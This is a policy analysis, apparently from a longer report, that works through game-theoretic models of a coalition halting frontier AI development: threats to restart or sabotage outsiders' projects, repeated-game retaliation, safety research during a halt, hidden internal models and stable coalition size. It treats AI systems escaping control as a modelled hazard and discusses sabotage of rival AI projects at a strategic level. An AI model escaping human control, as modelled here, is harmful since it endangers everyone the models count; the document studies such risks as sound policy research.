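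Suppose 60 per cent of laboratories with such proof are advanced, and a rival speeds up if it thinks the sender has at least a 40 per cent chance of being advanced. If the rival always sped up after a warning, so many advanced laboratories would keep quiet that speeding up would no longer be worthwhile, so in equilibrium it speeds up only some of the time. If a warning is worth 1.4 to the sender, and a rival's acceleration reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 2 and a less advanced one's by 1, Ding's formula gives a one-half probability that the rival speeds up after a warning. A subsidy that raised the value of a warning to 2.1 would produce 50 per cent more warnings, but the rival would speed up after three quarters of them.

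Voluntary warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if preventing one is the laboratory's only reward for sending them, because it would keep quiet if a warning raised the risk. With subsidies, warnings may no longer reduce the risk, because a laboratory can be rewarded for warnings that do more to speed up the rival than to prevent an accident. Ding also finds that adding a confidential reporting channel alongside public warnings makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning. A coalition could apply the same idea to a halt by showing outsiders that its training clusters are idle without revealing what its best models can do.

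## Threats that might restrain an outsider

A coalition that knows an outsider is advancing may still be able to stop it with a threat. The threat works if the outsider believes that the coalition will respond and that the response will leave the outsider worse off than holding back. But most responses also hurt the coalition. It gains by announcing a harsh response before the outsider moves, yet afterwards it will respond only if that is better for it than doing nothing. An outsider that can make the same comparison will ignore a bluff. In game theory, a threat is credible if carrying it out is the best choice when the time comes.

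Karl Mueller of RAND writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that leaders can make a threat that would harm their own state if carried out more believable by committing to it in public, so that backing down would hurt them politically. But leaders like to keep their options open, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to follow through in the past decade. Mueller adds that some threats are believable without a public commitment, because carrying them out is plainly in the state's own interest. The threat to resume development could be one of these.

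### Resuming development

In Gan's model of a US–Chinese pause, a country that discovers the other's breakout in time can restart or keep waiting. Restarting is better if

(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)χZ > (c − d) + (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)Y.

The left side is the value of the control over AI that the country expects to win back. Z is the value of full control, χ is the share the country expects from a race, and 1 − p<sub>2</sub> is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe when both advance. On the right, c − d is the extra cost of developing instead of pausing. The last term is the extra danger, because a second racer raises the probability of catastrophe from p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>2</sub>. Y is the value of survival apart from control.

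With Gan's main values, a restart recovers 0.6 × ½ × 4, or 1.2. The losses are 0.6 from development and 0.2 from added danger, or 0.8 in total. The threat to restart is credible because the gain exceeds the loss.

The danger of a race affects this condition by both increasing the expected loss from restarting and reducing the value of the control that a restart would recover, since control is worth nothing after a catastrophe. If the other values stay the same, restarting is no longer worthwhile once p<sub>2</sub> exceeds 53 per cent. Even if the outsider's programme were as dangerous alone as in a race, so that restarting added no danger, the limit would be 70 per cent.

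A coalition that greatly fears a race has trouble credibly threatening to start one. Gan's game assigns a race a 40 per cent risk, but in the AI Futures Project's scenario an immediate race carries an 80 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for a completed 36-month joint pause. At 80 per cent, the control that the coalition recovers by restarting is worth 0.4, less than the 0.6 it loses by developing. The coalition would rather keep waiting, and the outsider knows it. Monitoring can't help, because the coalition wouldn't restart even if it discovered that the outsider was developing.

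In Gan's example, the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, when safety research during the pause has made a race more survivable. The condition above implies that the danger of a race must by then have fallen from 80 per cent to between 47 and 70 per cent, depending on how dangerous the outsider would be alone. Until then, the parties would have to hold back without a credible threat. From that point, the agreement holds until month 10.4 at the normal price of monitoring.

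A much safer technology doesn't solve the problem either. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75 per cent, a race carries a 28 per cent risk and the threat to restart is credible from the first day. But avoiding the race is then worth less, so the countries will pay for less monitoring, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

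The same condition applies when a coalition faces an outsider that never signed anything. The outsider could try to remove the coalition's reason to restart by persuading it that a race between them would be fatal. The coalition could strengthen its threat by making a restart cheaper, for example by keeping its research teams together and its chips ready. If the extra cost of development fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the limit on p<sub>2</sub> would rise from 53 to 63 per cent. However, this would maintain the stock of idle chips that Tom Davidson compared to dry tinder.

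### Punishment over repeated rounds

In Gan's game, no player can punish a successful breakout because no decisions follow it. In Abraham and colleagues' second model, two countries repeatedly decide whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate. With probability k, a round passes without AGI and the game continues. Otherwise one country develops AGI, both receive the payoffs of the one-round model, and the game ends.

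In each round without AGI, both countries get a return from ordinary progress in AI. Each gets v<sub>C</sub> if both stay at baseline and v<sub>R</sub> if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets v<sub>T</sub> and the other gets v<sub>S</sub>.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times doesn't help. In the last round there is no future to protect, so both race. Nobody can then reward restraint in the round before, so both race there too, and so on back to the start. Abraham and colleagues avoid this by leaving the number of rounds uncertain. They consider a strategy of permanent retaliation, known as grim trigger, in which each country stays at baseline until the other accelerates and then accelerates in every later round. Restraint is an equilibrium if

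c + [k/(1 − k)](v<sub>C</sub> − v<sub>R</sub>) > (1 − k)g + k(v<sub>T</sub> − v<sub>R</sub>).

Here c is the shared danger from acceleration (in Gan's condition, it is a development cost), and g is how much a country's expected prize grows when it accelerates against a slower rival. The left side is what a country loses if its cheating turns restraint into a lasting race. The right side is what it gains in the single round before the other country responds.

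Take the earlier example with A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, so that g is 1.2, and let c be 1. In a single round, racing is dominant. Now suppose that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round (k = 0.9), and that the returns are v<sub>C</sub> = 0.3, v<sub>R</sub> = 0.2, v<sub>T</sub> = 0.5 and v<sub>S</sub> = 0.1. If each country had to choose one pace and keep it until AGI arrived, its expected total would be:

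| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| **Accelerate** | 11.7 | 7.8 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but permanent retaliation limits a cheat's head start to one round. If AGI arrives in that round, which has a 10 per cent chance, the cheat's expected payoff is 7.2. Otherwise it gets 0.5 and then faces a mutual race worth 7.8. Cheating yields 8.2 on average, compared with 9.7 for restraint, so restraint holds.

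Carrying out the threat is also in a country's interest. If its rival will accelerate from now on, accelerating is worth 7.8 to it, compared with 5.7 for staying at baseline. But both countries would do better to return to restraint than to keep punishing each other, so a country that cheats has little to fear if it expects its rival to agree to that return.

Slow discovery also weakens the threat. If the rival takes six rounds to notice, cheating is worth 9.6, slightly less than restraint. If it takes seven, cheating is worth 9.8, which is more than restraint. The detection condition from Gan's model gives the same result. For restraint to hold, the chance that discovery comes before AGI must be at least (T − C)/(T − R), which is 51 per cent in this example. That chance is 53 per cent if discovery takes six rounds and 48 per cent if it takes seven.

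### A victory that ends the game

Permanent retaliation requires a later round, and there would be none after a decisive victory. The model of Abraham and colleagues partly accounts for this, since AGI may arrive while only the cheat is accelerating. But it assumes that retaliation immediately restores even odds, whereas a real cheat would keep some of its head start.

If the cheat in the example keeps a 70 per cent chance of coming first for as long as the race lasts, cheating is worth 9.3. That is still less than the 9.7 from restraint, because the countries also care about their ordinary returns. Those returns matter much less if the first-mover advantage and the danger are both ten times as large (A = 64, c = 10). Restraint is then worth 36.7, while cheating is worth 38.1 if the head start lasts and 27.3 if retaliation cancels it. As the stakes grow further, the condition for restraint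 to hold despite a lasting head start approaches c > g, the condition in the one-round game. For a decisive prize, repetition therefore supports restraint only to the extent that retaliation can take the head start away. Gan cites a related result by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), who showed that fully informed rivals may still choose conflict because an advantage won today also brings future gains.

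The model also keeps the chance of AGI the same in every round, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries can foresee a date after which each will do better by cheating, whatever the other does, the argument about a final round applies again, and restraint can unravel backwards from that date. The threat is therefore more useful years before AGI than just before it. The model also doesn't describe a halt, since AGI arrives equally soon at either pace.

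James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI would end the game. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI could neither reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal in a first strike nor build a perfect defence against one. A nuclear-armed state that lost the race could still respond to coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war, which would limit the winner's leverage over it. If Fearon is right, the first-mover advantage is smaller against a state like China, and there is a later round in which punishment is possible. Outsiders without nuclear weapons would not have this protection.

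### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for restraining rivals by sabotage rests on the opposite view of AGI's military value. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put forward Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. In their account, a state that built superintelligence could dominate all others if it alone controlled the system, or endanger them if it lost control. Rivals would therefore disable such a project before it succeeded, by corrupting training runs or, at the extreme, attacking data centres. A state that expected this would not make an open bid for dominance.

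*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes ways to make these threats more orderly. States would discuss which activities they would not tolerate, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They would start with mild sabotage and escalate if a rival carried on. They would avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that others saw it as preparation for a breakout, and would eventually add inspections. The paper describes a standoff between major powers, but a coalition that has halted its own AI development could make the same threat to an outsider.

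Whether the coalition would carry out a threat to sabotage the outsider's project depends on the chances of success and of war. In the game from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, let W be the value of victory. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a coalition facing a determined racer gets −2.6W by waiting and −1.8W by racing. It gets 0 if sabotage ends the outsider's project for good. Without any risk of war, sabotage is better than racing if it succeeds more than 31 per cent of the time. If sabotage could also start a war as bad as a catastrophe, an 80 per cent chance of success makes it worthwhile only when the risk of war is below 14 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of success, that risk must be below 6 per cent.

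A higher chance of catastrophe makes a threat of sabotage more credible but a threat to restart development less credible. If that chance is 60 per cent instead of 20, the coalition would accept a risk of war of up to 47 per cent to carry out the attack that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. A coalition too frightened to restart might therefore still be willing to attack.

### The case against sabotage

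In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats and extends a criticism that he and two RAND colleagues had published earlier. He thinks the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, and there would be no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence first might also be able to block the attack. In the earlier commentary, Mazarr and his colleagues warned that both sides would watch each other so anxiously that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

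Several other critics focus on what the attacker would need to know. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that MAIM has the features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal assumes. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal in its present form doesn't meet the established conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it.

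Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these objections treat MAIM as a threat of retaliation, when it is a form of pre-emption. Nuclear deterrence promises punishment after an attack, so the victim must survive and know whom to punish. Pre-emption stops a project whether or not anyone can prove who did it. They think MAIM is feasible because large data centres are hard to move underground, security at most AI laboratories is poor, and powerful states could interrupt the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

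Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that red lines have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Mueller also sees an advantage in vagueness, since a precise line lets an opponent go right up to it safely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks by saying that most projections give months to years. If it proved too fast, states could draw the line earlier.

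Their answer to the attribution problem is convincing about prevention, but it doesn't show that the threat deters anyone. The RAND critics pointed out that a state which halts voluntarily loses its programme, just as it would if a rival destroyed it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Halting also costs less than a missile strike, because the state keeps data centres worth billions of dollars and can use them for other work. This difference is much smaller for cyberattacks that only spoil a training run.

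An outsider that isn't deterred will rebuild, and the coalition will then have to attack again. If each attack carried a 5 per cent risk of war, ten attacks would carry a risk of about 40 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such worries that the race to superintelligence causes the danger of escalation, whatever anyone thinks of MAIM. That may be true of a race between powers determined to dominate. But a coalition that has halted could restart development instead, so it must ask whether sabotage is more dangerous than that.

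The coalition must also consider how the outsider could retaliate. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept an exchange of attacks in which its opponent loses more than it does. If the coalition leads, its data centres are probably worth more than the outsider's. It also needs them to carry out its other threat, which is to restart development, and it could lose them if it provokes sabotage in return.

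### When both sides can strike first

Root's models treat sabotage as a policy that either side may choose from the outset, not as a punishment held in reserve. Repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that AGI might bring all make that rivalry less stable. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, repetition can instead sustain restraint, but only while retaliation still hurts and mutual restraint brings enough benefit in the meantime.

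The option to strike first can be dangerous even if nobody wants a conflict. Suppose that each side gets 0 if both refrain, −1 if it alone strikes, −2 if both strike and −3 if it alone is struck. This is an assurance game, and each side refrains if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the other will. If a side that strikes alone gets −0.25 instead of −1, perhaps because it can deny the attack, each side must be at least 80 per cent sure. Sabotage that is easy to deny and carries little penalty could therefore be harder to prevent than bombing, though each attack does less damage.

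Once Root adds shared catastrophic risks, the two sides can cooperate on non-proliferation, acting together to keep the technology from spreading. Unlike fear of each other, fear of the technology can give them a common interest.

### Speed, cost and escalation

The available threats differ in what happens after a mistake, and a coalition acting on uncertain intelligence will sometimes make one.

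| Threat | Speed | Cost to the coalition | Can the coalition undo it? | Danger of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume development | Perhaps a month or two to restart, longer to rebuild a lead | Development costs and a more dangerous race | Partly: it can stop again, but not unlearn what it has learned | A faster race, without an attack |
| Race in every later round | From the moment of discovery | All later gains from mutual restraint | Yes, but forgiveness weakens the threat | A lasting race |
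| Covert sabotage | Fast if the coalition has already gained access | Little money, but it may expose its methods | Partly: the outsider can repair software and replace equipment | Moderate, and higher with each repetition |
| Military strikes | Hours or days | Possibly a major war | No | Very high against a nuclear-armed state |

Trade measures such as export controls are slower than sabotage and less likely to start a war. Restarting AI development is the only one of these threats that the coalition can carry out entirely on its own territory, without access to the outsider's systems. It is also a fairly mild response to a false alarm if the coalition can soon stop again. But carrying out this threat ends the halt it was meant to protect, whereas sabotage leaves the halt in place if it works and stays limited.

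A threat of sabotage will also restrain an outsider only if the outsider expects to be left alone when it holds back. If it thinks the coalition will attack its data centres anyway, the threat gives it a reason to hurry. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and make their societies resilient enough to withstand the harm advanced AI might do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly favour preparing to withstand AI-enabled threats over trying to restrict the pace of AI.

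A resilient coalition is less vulnerable to an outsider's temporary lead, so it has less need to restart development early or attack. But Mazarr's version of resilience includes hiding and dispersing AI facilities to protect them from a first strike, and inspectors would have trouble telling these facilities from ones hidden for a breakout.

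## Safety research during a halt or slowdown

A coalition that stops making AI more capable can keep working on making it safe, which lowers the risk of whatever development follows. Safety research also changes the payoffs that decide whether restraint is worth keeping. Better safety can strengthen the case for restraint by reducing what members give up when they hold back, or weaken it by making a race less frightening.

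### How safety knowledge lowers the hazard

In Gan's model, AI endangers both the leader and the follower in two ways. State hazard comes from having a system in use, since each month gives it another chance to escape control. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. The hazard per month is

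(h + k × speed) × e<sup>−S</sup>,

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise with capability. At full speed, the leader puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research and 5 per cent into safety. It then gains 0.086 units of S a month, enough to halve the danger of a given system every eight months.

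More computing power speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns. Half of the normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power given to safety. If a halted leader moves all its capability computing to safety, that share rises from 5 to 55 per cent, but the leader learns only 2.2 times as fast. Even so, a year at that rate would cut the danger of any given system by 89 per cent.

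Step hazard stops during a halt, but state hazard continues. Halting therefore lowers the total risk only if the knowledge gained removes more risk than the extra months of exposure add. With Gan's parameters, state hazard is about 0.002 a month when the 18-month takeoff begins, so waiting adds little risk. At the end of a full-speed run it is about 0.6 a month, so a one-month halt at that point carries a more than 40 per cent chance of catastrophe.

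Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to slow down. Researchers use current AI systems to study safety, and if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to work with each generation. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety work. Gan's main case leaves out the benefit of more time with each generation, because it assumes that researchers learn the same amount from a month of safety work at every level of capability.

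### What a halt achieves

The next table gives Gan's probabilities of catastrophe from either country's AI. The halts include safety research and start at the beginning of the takeoff.

| Course of action | If the first to finish ends all danger | If each country's danger lasts until it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone halts for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both halt for 12 months | 27% | – |
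| Both halt for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both halt for 36 months | 2.3% | – |

In the middle column, a halt by the leader alone does almost as well as a joint halt of the same length. The leader's AI causes 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in a race, so making that AI safer removes most of the danger. A joint halt's main advantage is that it can last longer, because a leader that halts alone must restart after 12 months or let the follower overtake it.

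Most of the benefit comes from the safety work. If the leader halts for 12 months but gives the freed computing power to customers, the risk falls only from 80 to 71 per cent.

These figures are based on the assumption that full-speed development by one country carries a 75 per cent risk. They also depend on the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 36-month joint halt leaves a risk of 10.3 per cent instead of 2.3.

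### If the first to finish doesn't end the danger

Gan's main case explicitly assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either one builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The winner might, for example, use its AI to stop the other country's programme and help make its own later systems safe.

Without it, the follower keeps developing after the leader has finished, and continues to pose a danger until it finishes too. Gan also assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The risk after a 24-month joint halt is then 79 per cent instead of 7, almost entirely because of what the follower does afterwards.

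The favourable figures therefore hold only if the winner is powerful enough to end the danger its rival poses. A winner with that much power could probably also dominate its rival, and that prospect makes racing most tempting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that victory would be decisive. Anyone who shares their doubt has less reason to fear losing, but also less reason to rely on the 7 per cent figure.

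The follower's safety work greatly affects the risk. If the leader alone halts for 12 months and both dangers run their course, the risk is 94 per cent. It falls to 62 per cent if the follower learns as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk is 47 per cent. A coalition could therefore publish its safety research to reduce the danger from an outsider that refuses to sign anything, as long as the findings don't help the outsider build more capable systems.

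### Slowdowns that raise the risk

Instead of halting, a leader might impose rules on its own developers while the follower races. A risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the leader's monthly hazard below a limit, and moves the freed computing power into safety. Another rule lets developers use only older models in their AI research. If the follower didn't exist, these rules would cut the leader's risk from 75 per cent to 65 and 68 per cent. With the follower racing, they raise the global risk:

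| Leader's policy | Global risk | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Older models in research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% |
| 25% for safety, 5% for capability research | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| 25% for safety, 0.85% for capability research | 67% | 4% | 64% |

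(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The ceiling and the rule on older models both slow the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower, which has less safety knowledge, time to nearly catch up, and the leader takes longer to reach the point where the danger ends. Fixing capability research at a 5 per cent share works better because it spreads the delay over the whole period. But with a share of 0.85 per cent, the leader needs 47 months to finish, and the follower causes most of the risk without ever overtaking the leader.

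The increase in global risk also depends on the assumption that the first to finish ends all danger. Without that assumption, the risk is 99 per cent both in the race and under the ceiling, and 97 per cent when older models are used in research, so the rules make almost no difference to the risk instead of increasing it.

Taking computing power from customers lets a developer do more safety research without giving up any of its lead. Timing also matters, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk from then on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) shows this for a single developer. Raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 14.8 per cent throughout cuts the risk from 75 to 58 per cent. Starting with more than a third in safety and reducing the share later cuts the risk to 51 per cent, for the same loss of service to customers.

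More safety work is still a poor substitute for slowing down. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, requiring each to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent. A common speed limit lowers it to 4 per cent but lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69, long enough for a racing outsider to overtake them.

### A rising safety threshold

Gan's simulations take the follower's behaviour as given. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh instead ask how safety progress changes two firms' choices. The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, below the firms' maximum speed of 1. The hazard depends on how far the more capable firm has gone past the threshold. A firm's profit grows at the rate α as it advances and shrinks at the smaller rate β as its rival advances. Firms discount future profits at the rate r.

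Racing means that both firms always advance at full speed. Pacing means that two firms that are both at the threshold advance together at speed g, so neither is ever in danger. The full pacing strategy, described earlier, also covers firms that start apart or above the threshold.

To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard λ. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as the actual race, in which the danger may grow. For each unit of current profit, pacing is worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] and racing is worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]. Pacing is worth at least as much if

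λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where the right side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. A firm that slows down beside a rival that keeps racing gives up more, namely (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress continues to hurt it. This gives three ranges:

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium; lasting joint pacing from the threshold is not |
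| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium; racing is not |

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. If the firms are tied at the threshold, pacing is worth 0.400 and racing 0.345, so both prefer pacing.

Suppose one firm is at the threshold and its rival, 0.1 behind, will race whatever happens. The leader gets 0.340 if it slows to speed g until the rival draws level and then races, but 0.345 if it races at once, so it races. If the hazard were a constant 1.1, above the upper cut-off, the temporary slowdown would give the leader 0.327 and racing at once 0.323, so it would gain by slowing down even though its rival never does.

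### Two kinds of safety progress

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lets firms grow faster without danger. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cut-offs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Racing also becomes less dangerous, since the gap between the firms and the threshold widens more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this never outweighs the fact that pacing now sacrifices less growth, provided the hazard doesn't rise ever more steeply as the gap widens.

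Whether faster safety progress can rule out the race depends on whether the hazard jumps at the threshold or rises gradually above it. If the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as a firm crosses the threshold, racing stops being an equilibrium once g exceeds 0.55. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises by κ for each unit of distance above the threshold, faster safety progress lowers both the effective hazard and the cut-offs. In the example, racing is an equilibrium for κ up to about 7.4 when g is 0.5, and this limit falls only to 4 as g approaches 1. If κ is 3, no rate of safety progress in the model removes the racing equilibrium.

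Safety research could also make systems above the threshold less dangerous without raising the threshold any faster, and this favours racing. If researchers cut a constant hazard from 0.9 to 0.4 while g stays at 0.5, lasting joint pacing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms that were pacing safely would have reason to race, and if the race never ended, the constant hazard would make catastrophe certain. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found a similar reversal in their model of early deployment.

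Even cooperation between the firms may be unsafe. If the profits from advancing are large enough to outweigh discounting and danger, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns advancing at full speed, starting from the threshold. Both earn more than they would by pacing but accept a risk of disaster. Because the firms count only their own profits, the level of restraint that suits them best might not protect everyone else.

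### Hidden internal models

AI companies' internal models are more capable than the ones they release. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a model and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the new model. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

In the middle range of hazards, pacing therefore holds only if the lag is short enough. With the same values of α, β, r and g and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formula gives:

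| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The unit of time is long, since the firms value a profit one unit later at only 5 per cent of the same profit today. The closer the hazard is to the lower cut-off, the less firms lose when a secret advance sets off a race, so the rival has to find out sooner for restraint to hold. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company, such as those from the research organisation METR, could shorten this delay by making internal progress public.

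In this version of the model, an internal AI system brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. If the system could cause a disaster before deployment, the danger from secret racing would come before the reward, which would make secret racing less tempting.

### Safety research that is ineffective or advances capability

A halt that allows safety research needs a boundary between safety and capability work. Gan notes that the two are hard to tell apart and that legitimate safety research can make AI more capable. The model of agreements assumes that safety research does not increase capability.

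Even a small overlap between safety and capability research could let a halted leader keep advancing. Suppose a tenth of the computing power it spends on safety doubles as capability research. That is 5.5 per cent of its total computing power, compared with the 50 per cent it would spend on capability research at full speed. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the leader would still advance at a third of full speed and finish the takeoff after about 32 months without officially restarting. With an overlap of 1 per cent, it would advance at a tenth of full speed. Inspectors who checked only that the chips were running safety projects would miss this progress.

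Gan tests the problem for a single developer under 13 assumptions about how safety research works. The regulator must fix the shares of computing power in advance. If safety work doesn't advance capability, the risk is within 0.3 percentage points of what the regulator could have achieved with full knowledge. If safety work does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points in the main case, because safety work then causes less delay and a regulator who knew this would have required more of it.

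Safety research may also achieve less than the models assume. Gan chose the rate of learning to match another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. At that rate, a 12-month halt would reduce the danger of a given system by 89 per cent. The reduction would be 67 per cent if research were half as productive, and 20 per cent if it were a tenth as productive. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both a limit on monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months. Keeping both promises requires safety research to be at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured its productivity.

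Bad safety research can do harm by convincing developers that a dangerous system is safe. In Gan's model, safety knowledge never misleads anyone, and lessons from today's systems protect equally well against much stronger ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do, and everyone knows where it is. If both firms overestimated it and paced slightly above it, they would face a constant hazard for as long as they kept pacing.

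### Matched safety research as a treaty term

An agreement can require safety research as well as a halt. In one version of Gan's US–Chinese agreement, the follower must do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify this. In the simulations, this requirement lowers the risk after a 36-month joint halt from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent.

Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the agreement game, where the assumed risk under mutual restraint falls from 10 to 6.8 per cent. Restraint becomes worth 2.6 to each country instead of 2.5, while the payoffs from a breakout and a race stay the same. Cheating becomes less tempting, so the detection probability needed to deter it falls from 32 to 27 per cent. Both countries are also willing to pay more for monitoring. The response window they need therefore shrinks from 6.9 to 5.4 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5 instead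 of month 18.9.

The extra inspections will raise the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer than before if the increase is less than 27 per cent. The increase may be well below that if the inspectors who verify the halt can also check the safety programme.

The gain of 6.6 months assumes that research cuts risk by the same proportion as in the simulation. Each percentage point of risk removed adds about two months, so if research instead cut risk by the same 0.7 points as in the simulation, it would add only about a month and a half. Matched research matters more if the takeoff is slow. With a 36-month takeoff, it lowers the risk after a 36-month joint halt from 10.3 to 1.5 per cent, because most of the remaining danger comes from the follower.

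A less realistic assumption in Gan's game is that matched research makes only mutual restraint safer. If the agreement breaks down, the follower returns to its old safety programme, and the risks of a breakout and a race are the same as before. But its researchers would not forget what they had learned. If their knowledge also cut those two risks by about 9 per cent, the agreement would last no longer than it does without matched research. If it cut them by a third, as much as the risk under restraint falls, the countries would need a response window of 12.6 months. They have only 12 months at the start, so the agreement could not begin at the normal price of monitoring.

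The countries would then race. Even with the risk of catastrophe cut from 40 to about 27 per cent, racing is worth only about 1.4 to each country. Without matched research, they could have had an agreement worth 1.6 after the cost of monitoring, with a 10 per cent risk. Safety knowledge that makes a race safer can therefore leave both countries worse off. Negotiators could limit this problem by offering safety benefits that end when a country leaves, such as access to joint testing facilities, alongside knowledge that the country can keep.

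## How large a coalition must be, and who stays out

Most of the models so far have two players. With many states, each has to decide whether to join the halt, and a state that stays out still benefits when the others hold back. Economists have studied this kind of free-riding for decades in cartels and environmental treaties.

A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. D'Aspremont and colleagues introduced this test for cartels in 1983. Researchers who study treaties still use it, for example in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), which names free-riding as the reason stable agreements tend to be small.

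### Why only three states may join

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked through a simple case. Suppose holding back costs a state 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would lose 1.5, so it doesn't hold back. The members of a treaty choose whatever is best for them jointly. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by holding back, so they don't, but three would each get 0.5. With ten states, the payoffs are:

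| Members | Each member gets | It would get by leaving | Each outsider gets | It would get by joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | – | – |

Only the coalition of three passes both tests. If one of its members leaves, the other two stop holding back, but a state that leaves a coalition of four knows that the other three will keep holding back.

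If c is the cost of restraint to a state and d is the benefit its restraint gives each state, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number above c/d, however many states there are. In an example where that number is three, ten states achieve a total net benefit of 22.5, instead of the 75 they would get if all ten showed restraint. With 200 states, the coalition would still have three members, and the other 197 would free-ride.

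The ten states can't credibly agree that if one leaves, the other nine will stop holding back too, because the nine would then get 0 each instead of 6.5. Since they can meet and renegotiate, they would keep holding back, and the state thinking of leaving knows it. Barrett finds the same limit when the game repeats forever. Permanent retaliation isn't credible even between two countries, because both would rather renegotiate and resume cooperating. A temporary punishment, in which the others stop holding back only until the cheat has made up for its breach, can restrain two countries. It fails when there are too many countries, because the benefits that the punishers give up grow with their number.

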